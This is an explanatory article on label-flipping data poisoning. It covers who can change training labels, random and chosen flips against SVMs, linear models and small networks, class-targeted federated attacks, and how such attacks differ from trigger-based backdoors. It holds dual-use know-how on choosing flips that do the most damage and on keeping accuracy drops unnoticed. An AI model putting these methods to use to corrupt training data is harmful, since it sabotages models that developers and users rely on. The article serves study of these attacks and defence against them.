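# Label flipping as a data poisoning attack, and how it differs from trigger-based backdoors

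## What label flipping is, who can do it and what it is for

Label flipping is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data, in which the attacker changes the labels on some of the examples but leaves the examples themselves alone. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images long used in image-classification experiments, has 50,000 labelled training pictures in ten classes, with 5,000 in each. Suppose an attacker changes the label on 2,000 of the truck pictures from "truck" to "deer". A model trained with the altered labels will tend to call some trucks deer, including trucks that were never in the collection.

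A training example is a picture with its label, and the training set is the collection of all these examples. Developers hold back other labelled pictures, the test set, to see how the finished model does on images it wasn't trained on. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. The loss measures the disagreement between output and label. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class. If the model gives a picture a 0.90 probability of being a truck and 0.01 of being a deer, and the label is "truck", the loss is −ln 0.90, about 0.11. Changing only the label to "deer" raises the loss to −ln 0.01, about 4.6, which is more than forty times as large.

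The next adjustment therefore raises the probability of "deer" for that picture and, since all pictures share the same parameters, for pictures that resemble it. Enough of these adjustments will move the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model's top answer switches from one class to another, so that some real trucks end up on the deer side. The 3,000 correctly labeled truck pictures have the opposite effect. The outcome depends on how many labels the attacker changes and which ones. The 2,000 flips here are 40% of the truck class but only 4% of the training set. Papers quote both kinds of figure, so readers need to check whether a flip rate is a share of one class or of the whole training set.

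Data poisoning means changing a model's training data in order to change how the trained model behaves. Label flipping is a type of data poisoning that replaces an example's correct label with a wrong one and leaves the example itself unchanged. The term is sometimes used more broadly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines label flipping in its glossary as an attack by an adversary who can change only the labels. Its main text also lets the adversary generate new examples with wrong labels. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) uses the narrow sense. When trucks are relabeled as deer, trucks are the source class and deer are the target class.

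A clean-label attack is the opposite of a label flip, because the attacker alters the pictures slightly and leaves their labels correct. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts attacks that alter both picture and label in a separate category, along with most backdoors.

Many training sets contain wrong labels that nobody planted, because annotators get tired, instructions are vague, or some pictures are hard to make out. This honest label noise may be random, or it may follow a pattern, as when annotators keep confusing two similar breeds of dog. An attacker who flips labels at random produces errors that look like random noise, except that the attacker sets the amount. An attacker can instead choose flips to do damage, by picking the examples whose false labels will move the model furthest. Nobody can tell from a single wrong label which of these kinds it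 is. A model that copes well with honest noise will probably cope with random flips at the same rate, but this is little evidence of how it would cope with chosen ones.

### Who can change the labels

An attacker may be able to change a dataset's labels but not its data, because the two often come from different people. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than 14 million images, was labeled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone willing can do small tasks for a fee. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) point out that honest workers vary so much in quality that a colluding group could mislabel a dataset without being noticed. Collusion matters because one bad worker does little harm when the buyer collects several labels per image and takes the majority.

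The labels may also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on their own pictures, using a "teacher" model's predictions as the labels. Even if the developer can trust every picture, whoever supplied the teacher can corrupt the labels. These labels are usually probabilities spread over all the classes, so a malicious supplier can shift a label partway towards "deer", which a crowd worker choosing one class from a menu cannot do.

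Anyone with an account can mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", and those marks can become labels in the spam filter's next round of training. If an office filter retrains every week on everyone's mail, each employee can label a small part of its training data, and so can an intruder in an employee's account.

In federated learning, many participants, such as phone owners, train one model together without pooling their data. Each trains on their own device and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that a participant has complete control over the labels on their own device. The server never sees these labels. However, each participant holds only a small part of the data and knows little about the rest.

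An attacker can do damage while knowing little about the rest of the system. In the attack that *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes, every malicious participant relabels all their examples of the source class as the target class, which requires no knowledge of the other participants' data, the model's architecture or the loss. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) reports one case, in an undefended system trained on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, where the model's ability to recognise the attacked class fell by 10% with only 4% of the participants malicious.

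An insider can also flip labels. Labels are often stored in a separate file from the images, and a person with write access to that file can change them with a text editor. A checksum over the image files would stay the same. Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls and records of a dataset's origin and integrity against poisoning in general. For this version of the attack, those records have to cover the label file too.

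Some attackers can supply data but cannot choose its labels. People who write malware, for example, can submit as many files as they like to the services that collect samples, but they cannot flip the labels because antivirus signatures or other outside methods assign them.

It is hard to say how often these attacks happen. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world and list three documented targets: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter, to which attackers sent millions of emails; and the malware service VirusTotal. As they describe them, none of the three is a plain label flip. The closest case in the surveys is in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which describes how extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search with the tag "Jewish baby strollers". But these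 attackers added new pictures with false labels rather than changing the labels on old ones.

### What the attacker wants

The standard taxonomies agree on the main goals of poisoning but name them differently. One goal is to make the model perform badly on everything. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because a model nobody can rely on is effectively unavailable; other surveys call it "indiscriminate" or "untargeted". Vassilev and colleagues discuss label flipping mainly under this heading, as a simple method that requires no knowledge of the model but may require poisoning a large share of the training data. They add that a developer can usually detect such an attack because it lowers ordinary performance figures so much.

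An attacker with a narrower aim wants the model to get particular inputs wrong while still performing well on the rest. NIST calls this targeted poisoning and classes it as a violation of integrity, not availability. Vassilev and colleagues consider it almost trivial for an attacker who controls the labels, because the model will learn the desired wrong label from a few added examples. They give this as the reason most research on targeted poisoning assumes an attacker who cannot change the labels. This is largely why a literature search on targeted attacks brings up mostly clean-label work and little on label flipping.

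An attack on a whole class, such as all trucks, falls between these goals. NIST's definition of targeted poisoning refers to a small number of samples, yet the federated-learning work above calls its source-to-target flips "targeted" when they affect every image of a class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* more clearly separates two questions: whether the attacker cares which inputs are misclassified, and whether the attacker cares which wrong label they get. An attacker who wants trucks classified as deer cares about both, while one who just wants trucks to go unrecognised cares only about the inputs. In either case, the errors occur on ordinary pictures of trucks, and the attacker need do nothing more after training.

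In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small patch or a phrase, and trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. In an example from Jha and colleagues, the model classifies a truck as a deer when the picture has four small patches in its corners, but otherwise classifies it correctly. The attacker must therefore be able to alter both the training data and the later input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by changing training pictures as well as their labels, so an ordinary label flip is not a backdoor, although Jha and colleagues found a way to plant one by changing only the labels.

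Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who attacked a spam filter in 2008, described two motives for such an attack. A spammer might want to make the filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off and sees the advertisements. A contractor might want a rival's bid sent to the spam folder. Both attacks make the filter reject good mail. In the terminology of the time, both violated "availability", which covered any false alarm, while "integrity" referred to spam that got through. The NIST taxonomy would class the contractor's attack as a violation of integrity, so the terms can mean different things in older and newer papers.

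None of these lists of goals includes overfitting, which is usually a means to one of the other goals rather than a goal in itself. A model overfits when it fits its training set in ways that do not carry over to new data. In the extreme case, memorisation, it learns a training example's label even though the rest of the data does not support it. Large neural networks have spare capacity for this, and Zhao and colleagues note that they can memorise poisoned samples without doing noticeably worse on clean ones. An attacker gains nothing if the model is wrong only on a training picture that nobody will submit to it. The attacker benefits when the false label also causes errors on similar new inputs, or when the memorised example closely resembles the input the attacker wants misread.

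### Measuring the damage

Each goal needs its own measure. Suppose a model trained on flipped truck labels classifies 300 clean test images, 100 from each of three classes. The following table, called a confusion matrix, shows the results (the numbers are made up).

| True class | Model answers "truck" | Model answers "deer" | Model answers "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Deer | 2 | 97 | 1 |
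| Ship | 4 | 1 | 95 |

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, correctly labelled test images that the model classifies correctly. The correct classifications lie on the diagonal, so clean accuracy here is (60 + 97 + 95) / 300, or 84%. Class recall is the same share calculated within one row. The model recognises 60 of the 100 trucks, so recall is 60% for trucks, compared with 97% for deer and 95% for ships. In general, recall is TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of images of the class that the model identifies correctly and FN is the number it misses.

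Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack on one class, and it gets worse as the number of classes grows. With ten classes of equal size, a fall in truck recall from 95% to 60% lowers clean accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points if recall for the other classes stays the same. The target class's recall is not much help either. Deer recall in the table is excellent, but only 97 of the 133 images that the model classifies as deer are deer.

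A backdoor would barely change the figures in this table, so finding it takes another test, on images that carry the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of those images that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. If it labels 96 of 100 trucks with the patches as deer, the rate is 96%. The test has to exclude pictures of deer, because labelling them correctly would count as a success for the attack. Jha and colleagues call this measure poison test accuracy, and they judge an attack by how high it can push this figure while clean accuracy also stays high. The measure doesn't apply to a plain label flip, which has no trigger.

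### Early history

Poisoning is older than the current generation of neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The best-known early case is the 2008 work on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes gives every word a score according to how often it turns up in spam. Nelson and colleagues filled emails with an entire English dictionary and had the filter train on them as spam. This raised the scores of innocent words, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter was no longer worth using. That percentage understates how much text the attack added, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original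 mail combined.

This attack poisoned the training data without flipping any labels, since the attack emails were spam and were labeled as spam. Nelson and colleagues deliberately assumed that the attacker had no control over labels. They noted that an attacker who could get such emails labeled as legitimate might do more harm, by getting spam into the inbox.

Three years later, Blaine Nelson addressed labels directly in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011). He and his co-authors studied the support vector machine, a then-popular classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. They showed that an adversary who controlled some of the training data could subvert the classifier, and they proposed a correction to its underlying mathematics that made it more robust. They described the work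 as preliminary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* credits the paper as the origin of label-flip poisoning. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, followed in 2017.

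## Lowering overall accuracy with random and chosen flips

An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy can flip labels at random. This has little effect on many models, and arithmetic with two classes shows why.

### What random flips do in theory

For a given kind of input, such as emails that contain a certain set of words, let η (eta) be the probability that the input belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. Some emails are ambiguous, so η can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 whenever η is above one half, and no model can have a lower error rate on the same task.

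Now an attacker flips a share ρ (rho) of all the labels, picking them at random from both classes. An email of this kind can end up with the label 1 in two ways: it belongs to class 1 and the attacker left it alone, or it belongs to class 0 and the attacker flipped it. Adding the two probabilities gives

observed probability of label 1 = η(1 − ρ) + (1 − η)ρ = η + ρ(1 − 2η)

With η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Label 1 is still the more common label, though by a smaller margin, so the best answer for these emails is the same as before. Rearranging the formula shows that the distance from one half shrinks from η − ½ to (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½). While ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the observed probability stays on the same side of one half. At ρ = ½ the labels carry no information, and above that a good learner would learn the opposite of the true labels.

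In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) give a more general version of this formula, in which the flip rate can depend on the input and its class. They also prove a bound that holds for any classifier. A model's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. For random flips, the excess error on true labels is at most the excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ρ. It can therefore be up to 1.7 times the excess error on noisy labels at a flip rate of 20%, and up to 10 times at 45%. A model that predicts the noisy labels as well as possible has no excess error on the true labels at either rate.

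The argument depends on the attacker flipping both classes at the same rate. If all the flips go from class 1 to class 0, the observed probabilities of class 1 fall, which shifts the best boundary.

Random flips are weaker still when there are many classes, because the wrong labels are spread across them. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker flips 20% of the labels, picking each new label at random from the other nine. Of the truck pictures, 80% are still labeled "truck" and only about 2.2% are labeled "deer". The true label stays the most common one until the flip rate reaches 90%.

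### Why real models still lose accuracy

The calculation assumes a learner with unlimited data that can fit any boundary. Real training sets are finite, and a smaller lead is harder to detect in a small sample. Suppose a model classifies an email by a majority vote of the five most similar training emails, all of the kind above. With clean labels, each has a 0.9 chance of carrying the label 1, and the vote is wrong 0.9% of the time. After 20% random flips, that chance drops to 0.74, and the vote is wrong 11% of the time. Using 25 neighbours instead of five reduces this error to about 0.5%. As a rule of thumb, at flip rate ρ a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples to detect the lead as reliably as before, or 2.8 times as many at 20% and 100 times at 45%.

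Older papers disagree about how much label noise hurts, partly because their experimental setups differ. Cannings and colleagues point out that an earlier study, which found more harm to nearest-neighbour classifiers, used small datasets and few neighbours. They find that when the number of neighbours grows with the dataset, the effect is modest, and random flips sometimes improve the classifier slightly.

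A second reason is that the model may be too simple for the noisy data, even if it suited the clean data. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping round clouds of points, with 90% of the points in class 0 and 10% in class 1, and flipped 30% of the training labels. The best possible error rate was 7.0%. Nearest neighbours and the support vector machine (SVM) got close to it as the training set grew. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that fits a single bell-shaped cloud to each labelled group, did not, although it was ideal for the clean data. After the flips, each labelled group is a mixture of both clouds. Of every 1,000 training points, 340 now carry the label 1, and 270 of those belong to class 0. The method treats this mixture as one cloud and puts the boundary in the wrong place, and more data does not correct this. The problem does not arise when the two classes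 are equally common.

In a much worse case, random flips at any rate, however small, can reduce a linear model's accuracy to that of a coin toss. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio constructed the example, and *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) investigates its cause. The dataset has four points in a plane, all of class 1: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The model computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. With clean labels, it classifies all four points correctly. The noisy training set simulates random flips by combining many correctly labeled copies of the four points with one copy in which every label is flipped.

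The flipped copy of (1, 0) produces a large loss if the model is very confident about that point, which keeps w₁ small. The point at (γ, 5γ) affects w₂ more than w₁ because its second coordinate is five times its first, so training raises w₂ well above w₁. The two points at (γ, −γ) then have a negative score, γ(w₁ − w₂), so the model gets half the points wrong. For every flip rate, however low, there is a value of γ that produces this failure.

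Hundreds of papers cite this result, and most attribute it to either the loss function or boosting, the training method Long and Servedio examined, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Mansour and colleagues show that the same style of boosting recovers the best classifier on the same data, at any noise level, if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules instead of a linear model. The failure in this example therefore comes from the linear model. The data are contrived, so they give no reason to expect that 1% of random flips would ruin a linear spam filter, but they do show that the reassuring calculation with η and ρ guarantees nothing for a model that can't draw the right boundary.

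A very flexible model has the opposite problem: it can memorise individual false labels and then repeat them on similar new inputs.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested how random label flips affect three standard classifiers. Two were linear models, logistic regression and a linear SVM, and the third was a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They trained each one separately on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, with 8,000 training images in ten classes from each dataset. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

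| Dataset | Model | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
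| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

At 20% the linear models lost between 5 and 7 points, and the forest lost less than one. The forest probably lost less because each tree trains on a different random sample of the images, so a false label misleads some of the trees in one small region and the others outvote them. Khan and Abusaqer ran each setting once and tested on 2,000 images, so chance alone can move a figure in the table by about a point. This is probably why the linear SVM appears to do better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. The gap between the linear models and the forest is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

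### Choosing which labels to flip

Random flips are mostly wasted because some move the model's decision boundary one way, some move it the other way, and many have no effect. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip will want flips that all move the boundary in the same harmful direction.

Finding them means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Let y be the list of true labels, z the list after the attack and L the largest number of flips the attacker can afford. The attacker wants to

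choose z to maximise Error(w(z)),

where w(z) = the parameters that minimise the training loss on labels z,

and z differs from y in at most L places.

The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the developer trusts the labels they receive. In the outer problem, the attacker must predict the result of that training for each set of flips they consider. "Error" here means error on correctly labelled data. The attacker can't see the inputs the model will meet in future, so they estimate this error on either a separate set of labelled examples or the original training set with its true labels.

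An exact search for the best flips is infeasible. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100, and each one requires training a model. At a million models a second, the search would take about 17 million years. For SVMs, finding the best flips is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the dataset grows. Attackers therefore have to use shortcuts that find good flips but don't guarantee the best ones.

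The most direct shortcut is a greedy search, which chooses flips one at a time. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) flip one training label, retrain the model, record its loss on a separate validation set and restore the label. After doing this for every label, they make permanent the flip that raised the loss most. They repeat the procedure on the remaining labels until they have used up the budget. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 rounds of training, which is easy for a small linear model. A greedy search can miss flips that do harm only in combination, because it judges each flip by what it adds to those already chosen.

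Paudice and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier with three datasets: breast-cancer records, MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, and spam. Each training set had 100 examples, and they averaged the results over ten random splits. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. The rise on the digits is large partly because the original error was low, as 1s and 7s are easy to tell apart. The method also scales badly, since flipping 20% of the labels on all 13,007 images of 1s and 7s would take about 30 million rounds of training.

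### The attacks on support vector machines

Much of the early work on chosen flips concerned SVMs. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account. Although the online version is dated 2022, the work was done in about 2014, when SVMs were a common choice for spam and malware filters. Its results come from small datasets and small models.

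An SVM gives each point x a score f(x), and the sign of the score decides the class. A large positive or negative score means that the point lies far from the boundary. With labels y of +1 and −1, the hinge loss on each point is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). A point of class +1 with a score of 3 has no loss, and neither does any other point on the correct side whose score is above 1 or below −1. The developer could delete all such points without moving the boundary.

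Suppose the attacker flips the label of the point with a score of 3. Its loss rises from 0 to 4. The point previously had no influence on the boundary, but it now has one of the highest losses in the dataset, and training shifts or tilts the boundary towards it to reduce that loss. If the attacker instead flips a point close to the boundary, with a score of 0.2, the loss only rises from 0.8 to 1.2. The model's prediction for that point was already uncertain, so a small change is enough to fit the new label. Flipping confidently classified points therefore tends to move the boundary most.

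Xiao and colleagues compare four ways of choosing flips, and one of them, alfa-tilt, applies this idea directly. It favours points that the clean model classifies with confidence. It also draws a random line through the data and prefers positive points on one side and negative points on the other, so that the flips together rotate the boundary. Alfa-tilt repeats this with many random lines, retrains each time, and keeps the set of flips that rotates the boundary by the largest angle.

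The alfa method looks for labels that a new model would fit easily but that would have a high loss under the original model. It alternates between training a model on the current labels and choosing the flips that best separate the two models' losses, until the flips stop changing. A variant, alfa-cr, lets labels take values between −1 and +1 so that it can follow the gradient of the error, and rounds them to real flips as it goes. The last method, correlated clusters, starts from random single flips, tests additions to each, and keeps the most harmful groups. It was often the most damaging of the four methods and by far the slowest.

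In their first experiment, Xiao and colleagues used 200 artificial points in a plane for training and 800 for testing. They flipped 20 training labels, or 10%. When the boundary between the two classes was curved and the SVM could fit curves, chosen flips raised the test error from 2.5% (20 points) to 21.75% (174 points).

They then took 500 training examples from each of five real datasets and measured the error at increasing flip rates. With 20% of labels flipped, the four chosen-flip attacks brought the error close to 50% on most of the datasets, which is no better than random guessing when the two classes are the same size. Random flips hardly reached 30%, and neither did two crude rules that flipped the points farthest from the boundary or the points nearest to it.

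The "farthest first" rule did rather well against linear SVMs, which have only one straight boundary to move. It did badly against SVMs with curved boundaries, presumably because a curved boundary can bend around a few distant points and stay where it was elsewhere. Against these models, the attacker needs flips that reinforce each other in the right places, and distance alone doesn't reliably identify them.

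SVMs with bounded kernels are not protected against an attacker who flips a fixed number of labels and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Theorists had recommended these kernels because they limit the influence of any single training point, however extreme its features, which protects against an attacker who invents extreme data points. Xiao and colleagues found that the flexible boundary of the curved models could make label flipping more damaging, since well-placed flips can bend it.

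### Using gradients to choose flips

All these methods retrain a model many times to choose one set of flips. A newer approach chooses flips while the target model is training. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, apply it to federated learning and similar set-ups, where a server averages the participants' gradients in each round. A gradient is the list of slopes used to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss.

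The attacker controls the labels on part of each round's data and first computes the gradient that clean labels would give. A training step with this gradient would widen the gap between the score of an image's true class and the scores of the other classes. For each image under their control, the attacker finds the class whose gap from the true class would widen most, and calculates the increase. To push as hard as possible against what the model would have learned, the attacker then takes the images with the largest increases and relabels each as the class found for it.

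El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice of flips within the budget opposes the honest gradient more strongly in that round, for a multi-class form of logistic regression and a server that takes plain averages. The proof covers only a single step. The most harmful sequence of flips over a whole training run might be different, and they leave that problem open.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over six runs, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. The paper reports that the damage can be substantial with only 5% of the labels flipped. The rule also worked on a small two-layer neural network, although it was derived for a linear model. It still worked when the server replaced the average with a median or discarded the most extreme values, two common precautions against malicious participants. The malicious gradients were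 also hard to spot by size, since they were on average at most about 3% larger than those from honest participants.

The damage also depends on how many labels the attacker can choose from. Flipping every label in a tenth of the data and flipping half the labels in a fifth of it both corrupt 10% of the dataset. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that the second is often more damaging, because the attacker can skip examples where a flip would do little damage. The difference was clearest in a simple test with two digits. This suggests that an attacker who bribes annotators might do more damage by recruiting more of them and asking each to flip a smaller share of their labels.

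This attacker sees the model's parameters in every round and chooses new flips each time, which someone who had only stolen the password to a label file could not do. A label changed once in a stored dataset stays changed, whether or not it is still harmful fifty rounds later. The results therefore apply to a participant who stays in the system throughout training, and are weaker evidence about a single act of tampering before training starts.

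### Do chosen flips work on neural networks?

Most current image and language models are neural networks, and there is good evidence that these resist label flips, so the SVM results are less alarming than they look. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared several attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They added poisoned examples equal in number to 3% of the training set. One attack gave the added examples wrong labels. Their own attack left the labels correct and altered the images, using a second network to find the most harmful alterations. The table shows how much each attack lowered accuracy, in percentage points.

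| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from wrong labels | Loss from altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44 | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Convolutional networks are designed for images, and ResNet-18 is a deeper one with 18 layers. Wrong labels lowered the linear model's accuracy by 1.5 points and barely changed the networks' accuracy. Altered images lowered the networks' accuracy by between 1 and 5.5 points, so the networks were still vulnerable to other poisoning.

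But these flips followed a fixed rule. On MNIST, it replaced each digit y with 10 − y, which turns a 3 into a 7 regardless of the image and, as written, leaves every 5 correctly labelled. The comparison shows that networks tolerate a small number of such mechanical flips, but it doesn't test what an attacker could do by carefully choosing the same number of flips.

Lu and colleagues also report that adding as many wrongly labelled examples as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only about 0.1 points. This result is hard to reconcile with the fixed rule. If half of the 3s were labelled "7" and half of the 7s were labelled "3", the labels would be tied, and no learner could do better than guess between the two. If the wrong labels were spread over all the other digits, the correct label would still be by far the most common, which would fit the reported figure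 much better. In either case, the result concerns undirected noise.

The most direct evidence on chosen flips against networks comes from *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023). Its method, Falfa, is related to alfa and looks for labels that the poisoned network would fit well and the clean one would fit poorly. Once the networks' outputs are fixed, the usual loss for classifiers is a simple sum over the labels, so linear programming can find the best set of flips without trying combinations. The attacker retrains the network on those flips and repeats the calculation until the set stops changing, which took about two rounds on average. On the slowest dataset, the whole attack took 22 seconds, compared with nearly seven minutes for alfa.

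A network that withstands random label flips can still be vulnerable to chosen ones. Chang and colleagues tested Falfa on ten tabular datasets, such as medical and banking records, against a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The same number of flips chosen by Falfa lowered it by 7.6 points on average, with a range of 2.3 to 11.6 points across the datasets.

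Random flips lower accuracy on both the training set and clean test data, because the false labels follow no pattern that the model can learn. Chosen flips can form a consistent pattern that the model fits easily, so its training accuracy stays high or even rises while its accuracy on clean test data falls. A developer who judged the dataset by how well the model fits it could conclude that the task was easy, and would need correctly labelled test data to see the damage.

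These networks were small, and each was trained on only 455 to 1,600 examples. Lu and colleagues took two older attacks on the digits 1 and 7, held the poisoned share at 3%, and found that both became less effective as the training set grew. Those attacks altered images as well as labels, so the finding may not carry over exactly to plain flips. Still, it is a reason to be careful with every large effect reported in this literature. Paudice and colleagues trained on 100 examples, and Xiao and colleagues on 200 or 500. None of these studies tested a large network with millions of training images, so we can't assume that 10% of chosen flips would lower its accuracy by anything like 19 points.

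### How much the attacker needs to know

The other common objection, which the researchers largely concede, is that choosing flips takes knowledge that no real attacker has. Paudice and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its loss. They call these assumptions unrealistic in practice, but defend them as a way to find the worst case, which someone responsible for a critical system would want to know. Xiao and colleagues also assume perfect knowledge, and leave attacks with partial knowledge to future work.

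An attacker may plausibly have the training data, since anyone who can change a whole file of labels, such as an insider or a labelling contractor, can probably read the examples too. They may not have access to the model, but they could train a substitute on the same data, choose flips that damage it, and hope that those flips also damage the real model. Goldblum and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which flips chosen by following gradients succeeded against linear models (SVMs and logistic regression) that the attacker could not inspect.

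There is less evidence for neural networks. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that a participant could train a substitute on their own share of the data, which they expect would weaken the attack, but they report no test of this. Lu and colleagues tested substitutes, but with altered images rather than flips. Images designed against a convolutional network also lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points and of the three-layer network by 1.47 points. Images designed against logistic regression lowered the two networks' accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. If flips behave the same way, an attacker would not need to know the exact model but would have to guess the right kind, and the linear substitute that makes the greedy search computationally practical would be a poor guess for a network.

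## Making a model fail on one class

An attacker who only wants a model to fail on trucks doesn't need the searches or substitute models described above. They can relabel truck pictures as "deer" and leave every other label unchanged. All the flips in this source-to-target attack push the model toward the same error.

### How many flips it takes

Suppose every truck picture is unmistakable, and the attacker relabels a share q of them as deer. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of picture will label trucks as deer once q passes 50%. In CIFAR-10, this takes just over 2,500 of the 5,000 truck labels, which is only about 5% of the training set because trucks are one of ten equal classes.

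Spreading the flips evenly over the other nine classes takes many more flips. As with random flips, "truck" then stays the most common label until q reaches 90% (where 1 − q = q/9), or 4,500 flipped labels.

Pictures that were hard to classify in the first place need fewer flips. Take a kind of blurry picture that shows a dog 60% of the time and a cat 40% of the time, and let the attacker relabel a share q of all dogs as cats. For these pictures,

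share labelled "dog" = 0.6(1 − q)

share labelled "cat" = 0.4 + 0.6q

The two shares are equal when 1.2q = 0.2, so the model's answer changes once the attacker has flipped one sixth of the dog labels, about 17%. More generally, if pictures of some kind belong to the source class with probability p and otherwise to the target class, the answer changes at q = 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is 33% for p = 0.75, 44% for p = 0.9 and 50% for unambiguous pictures (p = 1).

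Recall on the source class should therefore fall gradually as the attacker flips more labels, with the model misclassifying the doubtful pictures first. Recall on the target class should rise slightly, because a model that calls every doubtful picture a cat gets more of the real cats right. This assumes the model learns the label frequencies accurately. A real network may switch its predictions at a lower or higher flip rate, so 49% can't be assumed safe.

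### Why total accuracy hides the attack

Clean accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set. If the attack lowers the recall of one class and of no other, then

loss of accuracy = (that class's share of the test set) × (fall in its recall)

Recall on the targeted class can fall by at most 100 percentage points, so the resulting loss of overall accuracy cannot exceed that class's share of the test set. The limit is 10 points with ten equal classes, 1 point with 100, and 0.1 points with 1,000. The last of these is smaller than the usual difference between two training runs.

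The limit holds only if no other class gets worse. An attack that also damages neighbouring classes can lower overall accuracy further, which makes it easier to notice. The limit depends on the class's share of the test set, so if that set contains very few examples of a class, the model could fail on all of them and the developer would see almost no change in accuracy.

### The standard federated experiment

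Vale Tolpegin and three co-authors tested this attack on convolutional networks in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. They divided the training images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at random among 50 simulated participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five participants, each trained the model for one pass over their own images, and the server averaged the five resulting models. Malicious participants relabelled every source-class image they held. Because the images were divided at random, making 10% of participants malicious flipped the labels of about 10% of the source-class images.

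When 40% of participants were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats, dog recall on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. By the formula, the fall of about 69 points in dog recall should alone have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, or 690 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the model must have classified about 300 more images of other classes correctly than before. Most of these were probably cats, since a model that never predicts "dog" can't mistake a cat for one.

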